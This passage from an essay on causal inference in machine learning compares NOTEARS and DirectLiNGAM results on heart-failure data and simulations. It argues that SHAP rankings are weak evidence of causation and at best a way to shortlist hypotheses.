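The two methods also disagree about the direction of causation. NOTEARS-MLP identifies age as the strongest cause of heart failure, while DirectLiNGAM identifies age as its strongest effect, which is impossible. They also give opposite directions for the arrows for glucose and creatinine. Hou and colleagues prefer NOTEARS-MLP partly because it gets age right, but that check relies on medical knowledge and can't show whether the method is right about variables whose role is less obvious. DirectLiNGAM doesn't account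 for hidden confounders, such as medicines that change both blood results and the course of the disease.

In the *FADO* simulations, DirectLiNGAM recovered effects almost perfectly when its assumptions held, but in nonlinear systems its estimates had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.57 with the true effects. The correlation for the linear version of NOTEARS was never above 0.51. The causal discovery step in the heart-failure study is therefore too weak to support a claim that important variables tend to be strong causes.

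### Rankings as a source of hypotheses

A common reply is that a ranking can be useful without proving anything. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) call for a move away from explainable AI in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, but even they accept that its tools can help with tasks such as debugging. They stress that its explanations concern how a model works, not how the world works. A defender can agree and still argue that a laboratory with 300 candidate molecules and money for ten experiments needs some way to choose what to test first.

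A SHAP ranking is probably a better way to shortlist possible causes than choosing at random, but other simple methods may do as well or better. In all eight settings simulated in *FADO*, each feature's plain correlation with the outcome tracked the true effects at least as well as SHAP did. One reason is that a good predictive model discards a cause once it has the mediator, while the earlier cause remains correlated with the outcome. A shortlist taken from a SHAP ranking may therefore leave out the causes that act furthest upstream, some of which may be the easiest to change.

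Researchers can use knowledge of the subject to improve the shortlist before running an experiment. They can remove features that come after the outcome, such as glucose in the diabetes model, and add known causes of the features that rank highly. Breakfast helps to predict diabetes only when glucose is also in the model, so a model refitted without glucose would give breakfast no importance.
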